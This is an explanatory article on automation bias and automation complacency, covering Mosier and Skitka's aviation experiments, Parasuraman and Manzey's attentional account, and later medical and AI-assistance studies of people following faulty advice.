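# Automation bias and complacency: how later reviews took up Kathleen Mosier's concept

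## Two separate ideas: automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias and automation complacency are psychological terms for two kinds of overreliance, which means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. People show automation bias when they use a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of seeking out and thinking through the information themselves. They show automation complacency when they monitor an automated system less than they should, and so miss its failures or notice them late. Both ideas come from aviation, where computers took over much of the flying and then much of the work of watching instruments and diagnosing faults. Researchers later applied them to medicine and AI assistance.

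### Mosier and Skitka's definition

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. They were writing about decision aids, systems that alert a person to a situation, recommend what to do, or both. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the bias by the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

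A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good answer with little effort. Following a decision aid is usually a sensible heuristic, because most aids are right most of the time. Like any shortcut, it can lead to errors when people use it indiscriminately.

Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, a driver sees that the blind-spot light is off, changes lanes without glancing over their shoulder, and cuts up a motorcyclist. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice although available evidence contradicts it, as when a driver obeys the satnav and turns past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. An observer can't tell from the error alone whether the driver missed the sign or saw it and trusted the satnav anyway.

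They proposed three causes, which Skitka explained in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The first is that people like to save mental effort, and an aid makes that easy. Scanning a panel of gauges is tedious if the computer will probably announce anything important.

People also credit the machine with superior ability. They tend to defer to authorities, and they can come to treat a computer somewhat like an authority when it seems more capable than they are.

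The remaining cause is shared responsibility. People put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. For instance, people clap and cheer less loudly in a crowd. In one experiment, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Mosier and Skitka suggested that a person may treat the computer as another member of the team and make less effort too.

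### The founding experiments

The first evidence of automation bias came before the term was coined. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) reported a flight simulation in which crews had to deal with an engine problem using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic versions. The more automated version sensed which items the crew had completed and marked them off, while the other required the crew to acknowledge each item. According to Aviation Today, 75% of the crews with the automated checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. Mosier and colleagues suggested that the checklist encouraged crews to read the aircraft's state from it instead of from the instruments, and so to gather less information.

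The gap is large, but the sample was probably small. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) described a simulation with the same three kinds of checklist and only twelve aircrews. If the percentages come from those crews, a few different decisions would have changed them a good deal.

In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers planted automation failures in these flights, and the pilots missed up to 55% of them.

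The researchers also triggered a false engine-fire message. Before the flights, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

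Of the pilots, 67% recalled seeing confirming signs that had not been there, and they used these signs to justify the shutdown. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, called this "phantom memory" and treated it as a case of people seeing what they expect to see. The finding doesn't show whether the pilots misperceived the panel during the flight or filled in the missing evidence later, when asked to explain the decision.

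Mosier and colleagues tried to reduce errors by making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Regardless of group, pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But this pattern came from an after-the-fact analysis, and conscientious pilots may simply both feel accountable and check more.

Nobody in the 1998 study flew without the automation, so a high rate of missed events might only have shown that the events were hard to notice. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick added a group without automation in 1999, in a study of 80 undergraduates using a basic flight simulator. Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

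Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took up most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the map and gauges. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that every other instrument was always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six.

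| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong advice | 65% wrong advice followed | No advice to follow |
| 88 on which the aid was right | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| All 100 | 89% correct | 84% correct |

The comparison in the top row is the important one for the concept. Both groups faced the same six events on the same displays, so the events can't have been too hard to notice, and people missed them because they had an aid. The commission errors are striking because the students knew that the gauges were infallible and the aid was not, so the only reasonable choice was to follow the gauges whenever the two disagreed. Nearly a quarter of the aided group followed the wrong advice all six times.

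The aided group still did better overall. The aid gained users about 11 correct responses over the 88 events where it was right and lost them about 6 over the 12 where it failed. On these figures, it would stop helping once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people kept relying on it just as heavily. This calculation only illustrates the trade-off, because people's reliance might well change and a wrong engine shutdown is far more serious than a missed button press.

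The same experiment gives mixed evidence on the three proposed causes. It shows little sign that relying on the aid saved the students effort. The aided group rated the task as just as difficult as the unaided group did, reported trying just as hard, and did no better on the joystick task. Exaggerated faith in the aid doesn't fit neatly either, because the students followed it into error even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought it caught about 81% of events, when it really caught 94%.

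Shared responsibility has more support. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But students who believed the aid made their responses more accurate also tended to make more of both errors, so some sort of faith in the machine may matter after all. The students answered these questions at the end of the session, so those who had followed the aid throughout might naturally have described it as having been in charge.

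A second person could reduce the carelessness that may come from sharing responsibility with a machine, or add to it. In a further experiment, Skitka had 48 students do a similar task alone and 96 do it in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Ordering people to verify the aid's advice did not help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. This may be because advice gives a forewarned person something to check, whereas a missing alert gives them no cue.

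### Complacency

Complacency entered the subject through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collected accounts of aviation incidents. The people who classified these accounts used "complacency" as a category, and in 1976 they defined it as self-satisfaction that could make someone less vigilant, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An analyst had to infer this state of mind from a written account of an incident. The risk is circular reasoning, in which the analyst infers complacency because a pilot missed something and then uses complacency to explain why the pilot missed it.

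Earl Wiener, a researcher on human factors in aviation, asked in a 1981 paper whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety, and called for experiments. About a decade later, Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist then at the Catholic University of America, and his colleagues ran one that isolated the effect. They measured how often people caught the failures of an automated system they were supposed to be supervising, rather than how self-satisfied they were.

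Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people over two experiments. In the main one, participants did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level, and monitored four meters for malfunctions. A computer usually detected each malfunction, lit a red warning light and fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the meter's pointer wandering and press a key.

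Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 adults, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others it alternated between those two levels. The researchers expected steady automation to do more harm. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. They therefore expected automation that kept changing to keep people's minds open.

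People with variable automation detected 82% of the computer's failures, while people with constant automation detected 33%. Both groups did equally well on the tracking and fuel tasks, so the higher detection rate did not come at the expense of those tasks. The groups had also been equally good at monitoring the meters by hand.

More surprisingly, among people with constant automation it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 of 16 malfunctions or only 9. They stopped catching the machine's failures even when it failed almost half the time, as long as its failure rate was steady. This differs from the everyday notion of complacency, in which people stop watching a machine because it hardly ever fails. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automated monitoring to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant group then improved but still did not catch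 up with the variable group.

When monitoring was the only task, participants detected nearly all the failures, whether the automation was constant or variable. This rules out plain boredom or poor eyesight as the explanation and points to competition between tasks. But the instructions left it unclear what participants ought to have been doing. The experimenters had told them to focus on tracking and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also that the automation was imperfect and that they must supervise it. Participants who looked at the meters only now and then were following part of these instructions, and critics later doubted that the experiment had shown complacency at all.

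### How the two ideas stood before 2010

The two lines of research were never fully separate. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley classified overreliance on automation as "misuse" and said it could lead to failures of monitoring or decision biases. But this classification left open whether both problems had the same psychological cause.

Skitka concluded that automation bias was not the result of a general tendency toward complacency, because students working without the automated aid missed only 3% of events. That result shows that the students weren't simply careless, but it doesn't separate bias from complacency in Parasuraman's sense, which also appears only when people have automation to rely on. An omission error in Skitka's experiment and a missed malfunction in Parasuraman's are very similar. In both, a pointer moves where it shouldn't, the computer gives no warning, and a person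 busy with a joystick fails to notice.

Researchers studied the two ideas in people with different jobs. Studies of complacency involved people who supervised an automated process and had to step in when it failed, while studies of automation bias involved people who made the decisions themselves, with a machine to alert and advise them. Commission errors occurred only in the second setting, because there the machine gave advice that a person could wrongly follow. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that much of what happened in the two settings nevertheless had a single cause.

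## Parasuraman and Manzey's case for a shared cause in attention

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They proposed that complacency and much automation bias occur because people withdraw attention from the information that would reveal an error.

### The argument

The case is easiest to make for omission errors, which closely resemble the missed malfunctions in Parasuraman's experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey treated both as failures of monitoring, which meant that researchers had been studying the same problem under two names.

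Commission errors are harder to explain by attention, because the person acts on bad advice instead of overlooking something. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote in 1999 that people might make these errors because they never looked for contradicting information, or because they found it and discounted it. Skitka treated these as competing explanations in the report to NASA. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that many commission errors came from not verifying an aid's advice against independent information before accepting it. Someone who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the instruments neglects them much as a complacent supervisor does.

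Parasuraman and Manzey also pointed out that the two problems arise in similar conditions. The automation's reliability affects both, and both occur in experts as well as novices. This is weaker evidence, because different problems can get worse in the same conditions. Tiredness, for example, makes people both forgetful and irritable.

The argument therefore depends mainly on how often people who follow wrong advice have failed to check it. The error alone doesn't show whether they checked. Suppose Alice, Ben and Carol are each looking after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. An alarm goes off and the aid diagnoses a faulty pressure sensor, when the real fault is a blocked nitrogen valve. Checking the nitrogen flow meter would reveal the mistake, because the meter reads far too low and would read normal if only the sensor were faulty.

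Alice accepts the diagnosis without opening the flow meter. Ben opens it, as he has after every alarm, but he looks without seeing, because he is thinking about his next task and doesn't take in the number. Carol's error is discounting, which means giving too little weight to contradicting information she has noticed. She reads the number and realises that it is too low, but decides that the aid is probably right.

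All three send the same wrong repair order. The attentional account explains the errors of Alice and Ben, who didn't give the meter enough attention, but not that of Carol, who paid attention and then trusted the wrong source. To tell the three apart, an experimenter has to know what each person looked at and what they took in.

### Counting the checks

Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system controls the cabin's air automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An alarm then comes on and an aid offers a diagnosis. The operator has to send the correct repair order while recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking an icon whenever it appears.

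The simulation hides each tank level, flow rate and graph until the operator clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis. They used this as a normative model, a standard for how much a person ought to check, and compared it with the recorded clicks. An operator who opened three of the four necessary readings would score 75%.

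The group first used this measure in an experiment with 24 people. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that 21% of participants followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Those who followed it had tended to check less. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked more thoroughly than those who had only heard that the aid might fail. But 21% of 24 is only five people, too few to say much about how people come to make the error.

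Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) found far more commission errors in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. In their experiment, 17 of 23 engineering students (74%) followed a wrong diagnosis. (The 2010 review gives 18 of 24, apparently counting a participant whom the researchers had excluded.) About 80% of those who erred had not made a full check.

They had also checked less during the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. They opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% among the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis. This is good evidence for the attentional account because the researchers measured the lack of checking before the error happened, rather than inferring it from the error.

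Other results from the same experiment fit the account less well. During training, half the students had encountered two faults that the aid failed to announce. When the aid first failed to announce a fault in the main session, only 18% of this group missed it, compared with 80% of the students who had only been told that failures could happen. But the experience did not affect how thoroughly students checked diagnoses or how many followed the wrong diagnosis.

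Students who made an omission error were no more likely to make a commission error. Bahner and colleagues concluded that the two were "independent phenomena". If both errors came from a general tendency to withdraw attention, the same people should have been prone to both.

A defender of the attentional account could reply that people withdraw attention from one function of an aid at a time. A student who has learned that the aid misses faults has no particular reason to doubt its diagnoses. This is plausible, but it makes the shared cause a similar process in each case, not a single trait that makes someone generally careless. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate link between the errors.

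### Full checks that failed

The 2012 paper described two further experiments. In the first, 56 engineering students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The other groups had aids that gave a diagnosis, gave a diagnosis with a list of actions, or carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed it. The researchers warned everyone with an aid to check its diagnoses. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about the next.

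Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the three types of aid. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose, and the wrong advice misled the students who followed it.

Of the 18 people who erred, 11 had opened every reading the normative model required, and 7 had skipped at least one. The 2010 review, apparently drawing on an earlier report of this experiment, described an even split. The difference is only a couple of people, but it matters to the argument because, on the later count, failing to open the information explains less than half of the errors.

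Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual, as if they had noticed nothing surprising. But a student who saw the contradiction and dismissed it at once would also have moved on quickly, so the timings don't rule out discounting.

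The second experiment, first reported by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) in *Misuse of automation*, tested this more directly. The researchers gave 88 engineering students the aid that carried out repairs. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The remaining student reported the contradicting readings correctly but couldn't give a clear reason for following the aid. Of the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

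| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Incomplete check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, with 23 students | 17 | About 80% | About 20% |
| 2012, first experiment | 18 of 42 with an aid | 7 | 11 |
| 2012, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Overall, roughly six in ten of these errors followed an incomplete check. Attention could therefore explain nearly all commission errors or only a modest majority, depending on what happened in the remaining cases. The recall test suggests that in most of those cases people looked without seeing, but it identified only four such people.

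Recall is also an imperfect guide to what someone noticed, because people who spot a contradiction have a reason to remember it, while those who miss its importance may forget it within seconds. The three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow described what they would have seen if the aid had been right. They may have misread the meter, or they may have read it correctly and then adjusted the memory to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. The same uncertainty applies to the pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of an engine fire, although the students' memories had less time to change because they answered immediately after deciding.

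There is some evidence that professionals also look without seeing. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight computer's mode and still made mistakes about the mode.

### The integrated model

Parasuraman and Manzey's model describes how this loss of attention might develop. It begins with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to leave things to the automation. This tendency depends on both the person (for example, how much they trust machines in general) and the automation (for example, how reliable it has been).

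The tendency does most harm when other tasks compete for attention. The operator then starts to favour those tasks and neglect the readings behind the aid's advice, and so loses awareness of the situation. Alice, for instance, knows the aid's advice about the nitrogen supply but no longer knows the supply's actual state. Her lost awareness leads to a wrong repair order only if the aid fails.

This delay matters because each time Alice skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she has a little more reason to skip the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey connected this to "learned carelessness", people's tendency to abandon precautions that never seem to be needed. A driver who has never met another car at a quiet junction, for example, may gradually stop slowing down for it. But when people notice a failure, they trust the automation less and check it more.

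The second 2012 experiment supports the part of the model about failures. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. Their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the extra checking lasted. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for the others.

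The evidence for learned carelessness is weaker. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, trust rose as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they did not check significantly less. Six of 22 students followed a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. The model predicts more errors after the longer run, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

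In the first 2012 experiment, students opened fewer readings over time, but they dropped only those that were useful but not necessary. Manzey and colleagues considered this a sensible way to save effort. They also acknowledged that a few hours in a laboratory may not reproduce habits that real operators form over months or years. The experiments therefore found little evidence of learned carelessness but can't rule it out in a control room.

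### What falls outside the account

Parasuraman and Manzey did not claim that inattention explains every commission error. They excluded discounting, because a person like Carol has attended to the evidence but weighed it badly. They also excluded users who can't check the advice. Someone who has no flow meter, or doesn't know what it should show, may follow wrong advice however attentive they are.

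It can be hard to tell whether a case falls inside these limits. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid that identified whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots often followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They didn't have to open a display to get this information, but they may have been too busy to notice it, or they may have noticed it and trusted the aid more.

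Other users can check an aid's output but find it laborious. Verification complexity is how demanding it is to check whether the output is right. In the first 2012 experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a check required only two readings, and 91.1% when they also had to change the system's settings and watch what happened. The drop was greatest among students whose aid carried out repairs for them. Most of these students still opened the readings but tended to skip changing the settings. They may have been inattentive or decided that the extra work wasn't worth it.

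### Whether training helps

Parasuraman and Manzey stated in the summary of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is too strong if it means that training makes no difference, because training reduced the bias in Skitka's students without preventing it. After learning about the bias, they made about a third fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. Skitka and colleagues (2000) also reported this benefit in *Automation bias and errors*.

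The benefit has been inconsistent. In later work with students and professional pilots, the same researchers found that this kind of training reduced omission errors in the students. Training may reduce either kind of error, but these results give little basis for predicting which.

The AutoCAMS experiments suggest that experiencing an aid's failure prepares people better than being warned about it. The researchers warned all the participants that the aid could be wrong, and many still followed it when it was. Those who had seen it fail did better, but only at catching the kind of failure they had seen. Unannounced faults made students watch the system more closely but did not make them check diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues noted that in an earlier experiment, wrong diagnoses had made people check diagnoses but not watch more closely between alarms. They recommended that training include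 failures of each function the operator will rely on.

Social pressure has not reliably reduced the bias either. Neither accountability in the study by Mosier and colleagues nor a partner in Skitka's made much difference, and later research found that the bias persisted in crews of professional pilots too. A second person adds protection only if they check the evidence themselves.

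## Automation bias as a general name for overreliance in medicine and AI research

Reviewers in medicine tend to use "automation bias" for overreliance of any kind, without requiring evidence of what went on in the person's mind, because their question is a practical one. A hospital considering a decision aid needs to know how often the aid will turn a good decision into a bad one, and how often it will do the reverse. If a doctor follows wrong advice and prescribes a dangerous drug, the patient comes to the same harm whether the doctor never opened the drug reference, looked at it but missed the warning, or read the warning and trusted the computer anyway.

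### How often advice makes decisions worse

In *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) defined automation bias as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". Kate Goddard gave a fuller account of the review in a doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). The search terms included "complacency", "over reliance" and "confirmation bias", because other researchers had used these terms for much the same thing. The search returned 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. Goddard examined the papers on complacency separately but kept them in the review, because both problems could produce the same errors and complacency had no agreed definition.

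Goddard judged only four of the studies good enough and similar enough to pool. In three of them, people read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were computer-generated or handwritten. People made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54%) when the computer's output was wrong, and 172 times out of 407 (42%) when they worked without it. Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%.

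That relative increase amounts to about 12 extra errors in every 100 decisions. The other 42 errors would presumably have happened anyway, because the cases were hard. Someone who counted how often people agreed with the wrong advice would blame the aid for over four times as many errors as it caused. The nurses' study also fits poorly with the rest, because the nurses had to check a computer-generated order and were not given advice about it.

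Goddard considered negative consultations a clearer measure. In a negative consultation, a person changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the aid's advice, so the count excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. Four studies found negative consultations in 6% to 11% of cases. The lowest rate came from Friedman and colleagues (1999), who found that two diagnostic programs led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop it in 6%. The highest came from a study in which doctors looked up answers in electronic sources they had chosen themselves, which is quite different from following a machine's cue.

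These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was right. For example, in Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners each prescribed for 20 fictional patients, before and after seeing advice that was right 70% of the time. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of the 520 cases, and changed a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%, or about 27 cases.

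The advice was wrong in only 156 cases, and the doctors were probably right beforehand in about half of those, since that was their overall rate. If all the changes for the worse happened in those 156 cases, wrong advice overturned roughly a third of the correct decisions it could have overturned, a larger problem than the overall figure suggests. A hospital whose aid was wrong more or less often than Goddard's would get a different overall figure even if its doctors behaved the same way. Very few of the medical studies in the review stated how reliable their aid was.

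The review also covered what increases or reduces the bias. People relied more on an aid when they trusted it and less when they were confident in their own judgement. Experience at the task generally helped. Heavy workloads and time pressure seemed to increase reliance, although in one study people performed better on harder trials. Screen design also mattered. In one study, doctors were more likely to switch to a wrong answer when the program displayed it prominently. In another, people relied on an aid more appropriately when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice instead of one overall figure.

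Many of these findings rest on one or a few studies. The published review's abstract lists training and accountability among the things that reduce the bias, but the thesis describes conflicting results for both.

### A mammography result with two names

A study of breast screening shows how both terms can apply to the same errors. In screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall the patient for further tests. Some use a computer tool that marks areas they might otherwise overlook. The tool's designers did not intend the marks to indicate whether an area is cancerous.

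Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers do when a CAD tool misses a cancer. They gave 20 readers the mammograms of 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, along with the tool's marks. The tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, a much higher rate than the readers had seen in an earlier trial of the same tool, and nobody told them. The readers did so badly that the researchers then showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the tool, to find out whether the cases were just hard.

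| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the tool | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that the tool marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 where it marked only the wrong areas | 53% | 66% |
| 9 that it left unmarked | 21% | 46% |

The difficulty of the cases doesn't account for the gap in the bottom row. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Without those six, readers with the tool recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. Only five unmarked cancers remained, so the size of the effect depends heavily on a few images.

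The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the groups may well have differed. Readers with the tool recalled fewer cancers of every kind, even those it had marked correctly, and fewer healthy patients, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. A greater reluctance to recall anyone would explain some of this pattern, but it would less easily explain why the gap was widest for the cancers with no marks at all.

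Alberdi and colleagues described the result as a possible case of automation bias and compared it to the omission errors of Skitka's students. One explanation they offered was complacency, with readers stopping their search too early when they saw no marks. But they also had reason to believe that some readers had found the suspicious area, noticed that the tool had not marked it, and taken this as reassurance. Those readers had paid attention, but had used a tool for finding suspicious areas as if it could also judge them.

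The following year, the same researchers put "automation bias" in the title of a conference paper, *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2005). They noted that treating an unmarked case as healthy is arguably rational, because unmarked cases nearly always are. By the time of *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues had concluded that the effects "could not be attributed to complacency" and could occur even in readers who said they mistrusted the tool. The effects kept the name "automation bias" after complacency, earlier considered a possible cause, was rejected.

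The earlier trial of the tool is also a reason for caution about negative consultations. Its 50 readers saw every case twice, with and without the marks, at least a week apart. When Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that readers had made a different recall decision about the same case around 28% of the time. The marks may have caused some of these changes, but experts also change their minds without advice. Such changes are probably rarer when someone reconsiders a case within minutes. Still, unless a study includes people who reconsider without advice, it will count some of these ordinary changes as negative consultations.

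### Overreliance without competing tasks

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, treated this as the prevailing view of automation bias, thereby applying Mosier and Skitka's term to the research on complacency. They then checked this view against 40 papers, selected from 890, in which people could have done the task by hand and could have verified the automation's output. Only six of the 40 came from health care.

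Lyell and Coiera found automation bias among people who had only one task to do. These tasks usually involved diagnosis, not monitoring, and they had high verification complexity, meaning that the computer's output was hard to check. A doctor checking a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram has to read the electrocardiogram, which is the job the computer was supposed to help with, while a person checking a warning light may only have to glance at a gauge.

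Competing tasks can't be a necessary cause of automation bias in the broad sense, because a doctor can show it while reading a single heart trace with nothing else to do. Lyell and Coiera suggested that total mental load matters, whether it comes from one hard task or several easy ones.

Parasuraman and Manzey's claim about complacency could still be true despite the single-task cases that Lyell and Coiera found. Those cases were mostly about diagnosis, whereas in Parasuraman's experiments people caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task. People may need a distraction before they stop watching a gauge, but not before they accept a diagnosis that would be tedious to check.

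The evidence that verification complexity causes automation bias was indirect. The reviewers rated the complexity of tasks that others had designed for other purposes, and a complex task differs from a simple one in many ways. Few of the studies had tested the bias for statistical significance against a control condition.

A direct test in the same year did not support the idea. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients. Every list included one medicine dangerous for that patient. The students had no aid for some patients, an aid that warned them about the dangerous medicine for others, and a faulty aid for the rest, which missed the danger and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. They could always open a drug reference with one click, and the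 experimenters told them to believe it over the aid.

Students missed the dangerous medicine 49% of the time without an aid, 8% with the correct aid and 78% with the faulty one. They left out the safe medicine 64% of the time when the faulty aid raised its false alarm, compared with 7% without an aid.

The simple cases had three medicines to prescribe, while the complex ones had eight medicines and more information about the patient. Students with the faulty aid missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of the simple cases and 75% of the complex ones, not a significant difference. If harder checking causes overreliance, the faulty aid should have caused more errors in the complex cases. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no significant difference either.

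A defender of verification complexity could reply that the complex cases gave students more to check but nothing harder to check, since verifying a false alarm still meant reading one page of the drug reference. This defence is reasonable for commission errors but weaker for omission errors, because a student looking for a danger the aid had not flagged had to check eight medicines instead of three.

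A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), found that students who made omission errors had experienced a lower mental load than those who did not. This is the opposite of what one would expect if overload caused the errors. It makes sense if checking is what takes the effort, since people who skip it would then have a lower load.

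The students also spent less time in the drug reference when they had an aid. They spent 34% of their time there without one, 27% with the faulty aid and 18% with the correct one. So the aid replaced some of their own searching, as Mosier and Skitka's definition requires. But 46% of those who opened the page contradicting a false alarm followed the alarm anyway. They may have looked at the page without taking it in, or discounted what they read. Some may not have understood it, since even without an aid 35% of the students missed a dangerous medicine after opening the page that would have revealed it.

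### Advice from AI

Reviewers have applied the term to AI, often redefining it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as accepting automated recommendations "while disregarding contradictory information". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, also from 2026, describes it as over-trusting a system's suggestions and discounting evidence against them.

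Taken literally, these definitions describe someone who has the contradicting evidence and sets it aside, as Carol does in the spacecraft example. Mosier and Skitka's definition instead centred on people who don't look for the evidence. The same term therefore covers two rather different failings, and the experiments often can't show which one occurred.

The clearest experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* is of this kind. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%.

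These drops are not directly comparable to the 26% increase in risk that Goddard reported, though they look far worse. Goddard compared wrong advice with no advice, whereas these drops are the difference between results with right advice and results with wrong advice. Part of each drop therefore comes from losing a helpful suggestion rather than from being misled.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who took part in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Around 70% of the participants consulted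 the suggestions, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

Doctors who received suggestions without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty suggestions. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's suggestions contained errors, so the effect on those cases was presumably larger. If those cases accounted for the whole adjusted difference in reasoning scores, the effect would be about 28 points per case.

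The researchers attributed the difference to automation bias. This is fair in the broad sense of the term, because the doctors had training and were free to ignore the advice, and the errors still lowered their scores. But the trial had no group without AI. Some doctors may have had the right diagnosis and abandoned it, while others may have been unable to find it alone and only lacked the help that the first group received. Asking for a diagnosis before showing the suggestion would separate these cases, which is why counting negative consultations is useful. It might also change the result, since people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

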